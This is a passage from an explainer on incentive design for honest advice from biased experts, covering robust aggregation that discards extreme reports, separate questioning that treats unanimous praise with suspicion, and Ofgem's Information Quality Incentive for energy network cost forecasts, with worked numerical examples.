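Accuracy pay can also give the third expert a reason to use her data, because her pay depends on her report even when the decision doesn't. Accuracy pay requires a budget and an observable outcome, while Glazer and Rubinstein's mechanism requires experts who share the public's goal, which excludes a landowner who wants small barriers regardless of the consequences.

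### Discarding extreme reports

An institution can also accept that some advisers will lie, and limit the damage they do. Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, assume that up to *k* experts know the others' reports, work together and may report anything, while the rest are honest. The principal drops the *k* lowest and *k* highest reports and averages the rest, as some sports do with judges' scores.

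Guo and Kong compare each method with an ideal one that knows how the honest experts' data is related and which reports are honest. They prove that when experts report only "high" or "low", and the share of liars is small enough, dropping the extremes minimizes the largest possible shortfall in average absolute error. If *a* is the share of liars, the part of the shortfall that they cause grows roughly in proportion to

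a / (1 − 2a).

This is 0.125 if a tenth of the experts are liars and 0.5 if a quarter are. The number of experts doesn't affect it, so a larger panel with the same share of liars is no safer. Similarly, enlarging the panel in the budget model doesn't reduce manipulation if the average stake stays the same.

The method works quite differently from accuracy payments. Suppose the city's 20 experts believe 0.31, 0.32 and so on up to 0.50, and the one who believes 0.40 misreports. If the city drops the highest and the lowest report, her effect on spending changes as follows:

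| Her report | Extra spending with all reports | Extra spending without the two extremes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | $3 million | $556,000 |
| 0.46 | $300,000 | $333,000 |

Discarding the highest and lowest reports removes most of the effect of a large lie but makes a small one slightly more effective, because the false report now counts as one of 18 instead of one of 20. An adviser paid for accuracy loses a lot of money by telling a large lie but little by telling a small one. Once the payments have reduced the exaggeration to 0.06, discarding reports gives no further benefit.

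The city can use this method without payments, an observable outcome, or knowledge of how much the liars have at stake. But it must know roughly how many liars there are and have some other reason to trust the rest. Guo and Kong suggest that suitable incentives could keep the honest experts honest, which would require payments after all. They also find that a small group of liars can do serious damage in more general settings, with richer reports or less regular data.

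### Distrusting agreement

The scrutiny scheme and discarding extremes both treat agreement as a good sign. But agreement can be a reason for suspicion if all the advisers share a bias and each knows something different. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026, revised version) shows how a principal can use this.

Their simplest example has two advisers. In a firm, these could be two managers who each know one part of a project's value. Each part is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1 million dollars. The board gains the sum of the two parts. Each manager gains that sum plus 3 million, so both always want the project. If they reported jointly, they would recommend it every time, and the board would learn nothing.

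The board can do better by asking them separately and adding up their answers. It rejects the project if the total is negative, accepts it if the total is zero, and accepts it only one time in three if the total is positive. A manager whose part is −1 then has nothing to gain by lying. If he is honest, the project goes ahead only when his colleague reports +1. That happens a third of the time and earns him 3 million, so he averages 1 million. If he claims 0, the project also goes ahead when his colleague reports 0, which earns him 2 million. But when his colleague reports +1, the total is now positive, so the board accepts only one time in three. His average is still (2 + 3/3)/3 = 1 million.

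When the managers are honest, this rule earns the board about $148,000 on average. The board would earn $444,000 if it didn't have to reject good projects to keep them honest, and nothing without their information.

Best and colleagues find that, with very many advisers, the best rule is to accept when the reports fall in a middle range and reject when they are poor or *too* good. A few false reports among thousands can then turn a favourable total into a suspicious one. They suggest that Amazon may do something similar when it removes fake reviews, since it appears to delete some five-star reviews when a product has too many. However large the group, the rule does worse than free and honest information would, because each adviser holds information that the others can't replace.

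A board would find it hard to reject a project on the grounds that everybody had praised it. Best and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no decisions, a secretary can solve this problem by collecting the reports, applying the rule, and telling the board only "accept" or "reject". In the example with two managers, the projects the secretary rejects would lose about $267,000 on average, so the board does best to follow the advice even though it is free to ignore it. The institution would keep its discretion but couldn't see the individual reports, which would conflict with the FDA's practice of holding committee hearings in public.

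The rule also depends on knowing which way the advisers are biased, by how much, and how likely different reports are when everybody is honest, none of which the budget model requires. Unlike the scrutiny scheme, neither approach needs the advisers' information to be related.

### A regulator that paid for forecasts

Accuracy payments suit decisions in which a smooth, published formula turns reports into an amount, the outcome comes soon and is easy to measure, and the advisers' interests are mainly financial. It also helps if the principal makes many similar decisions, because it can then learn how large the stakes are. Regulating the prices of energy networks has most of these features. The regulator decides how much each company may spend and recover from its customers over several years. The company knows its likely costs best, and its accounts later show what it spent.

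Ofgem, the British energy regulator, used a formula for this called the Information Quality Incentive. According to Utility Week, Ofgem set a benchmark by combining companies' cost forecasts with its own estimates, giving more weight to its own. The gap between a company's forecast and the benchmark determined the company's *sharing factor*, the share of any underspending it could keep. The appeal decision *British Gas Trading Limited* lists an upfront reward or penalty as another part of the scheme.

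A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a formula can reward honesty. Suppose the regulator expects costs of £100 million. A company that forecasts the same amount keeps 50% of what it saves, and its share falls by half a percentage point for every extra million in its forecast. If it expects costs of £100 million but forecasts £110 million, it gets a larger allowance but keeps only 45% of any saving. The regulator can choose the upfront payments so that a company whose forecast is wrong by *d* million pounds expects to lose

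0.0025 × d²

million pounds compared with an honest forecast. An exaggeration of £10 million then costs it £250,000. This is a proper scoring rule for the expected cost, and it already takes into account what the larger allowance is worth to the company, as in Boutilier's compensation rule.

The payment scheme can't take into account interests the regulator doesn't know about. Suppose the company thinks a higher forecast will also make the regulator more generous in the next round of price controls, which makes each extra pound in the forecast worth five pence to it. The company then does best by exaggerating by exactly £10 million. When it later spends only £100 million, it looks efficient.

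In *business plans and totex incentive workshop 26 september 2018* (2018), Ofgem reported that companies in three sectors had submitted forecasts systematically above the costs they now expected by the end of the price controls. Ofgem noted that greater efficiency or better service could explain part of the gap, but that the companies might also have forecast more than they expected to spend. The comparison doesn't show what the companies would have forecast without the incentive, so we can't tell from it whether the incentive reduced any exaggeration.

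Ofgem decided that other designs might work better, and Utility Week reported that Ofgem planned to drop the formula for the next price controls. The later Business Plan Incentive relies more on judgement. In *BPI incentives at the RIIO GD3* (2025), Northern Gas Networks, one of the regulated companies, describes it as a change in a company's allowed return based on how good and ambitious Ofgem considers its plan. Ofgem's *RIIO 3 Final Determinations overview* (2025) assesses plans on minimum requirements, costs and quality. A company now has to persuade the regulator that its plan is ambitious, and it can't calculate in advance exactly what an exaggerated forecast will cost it.
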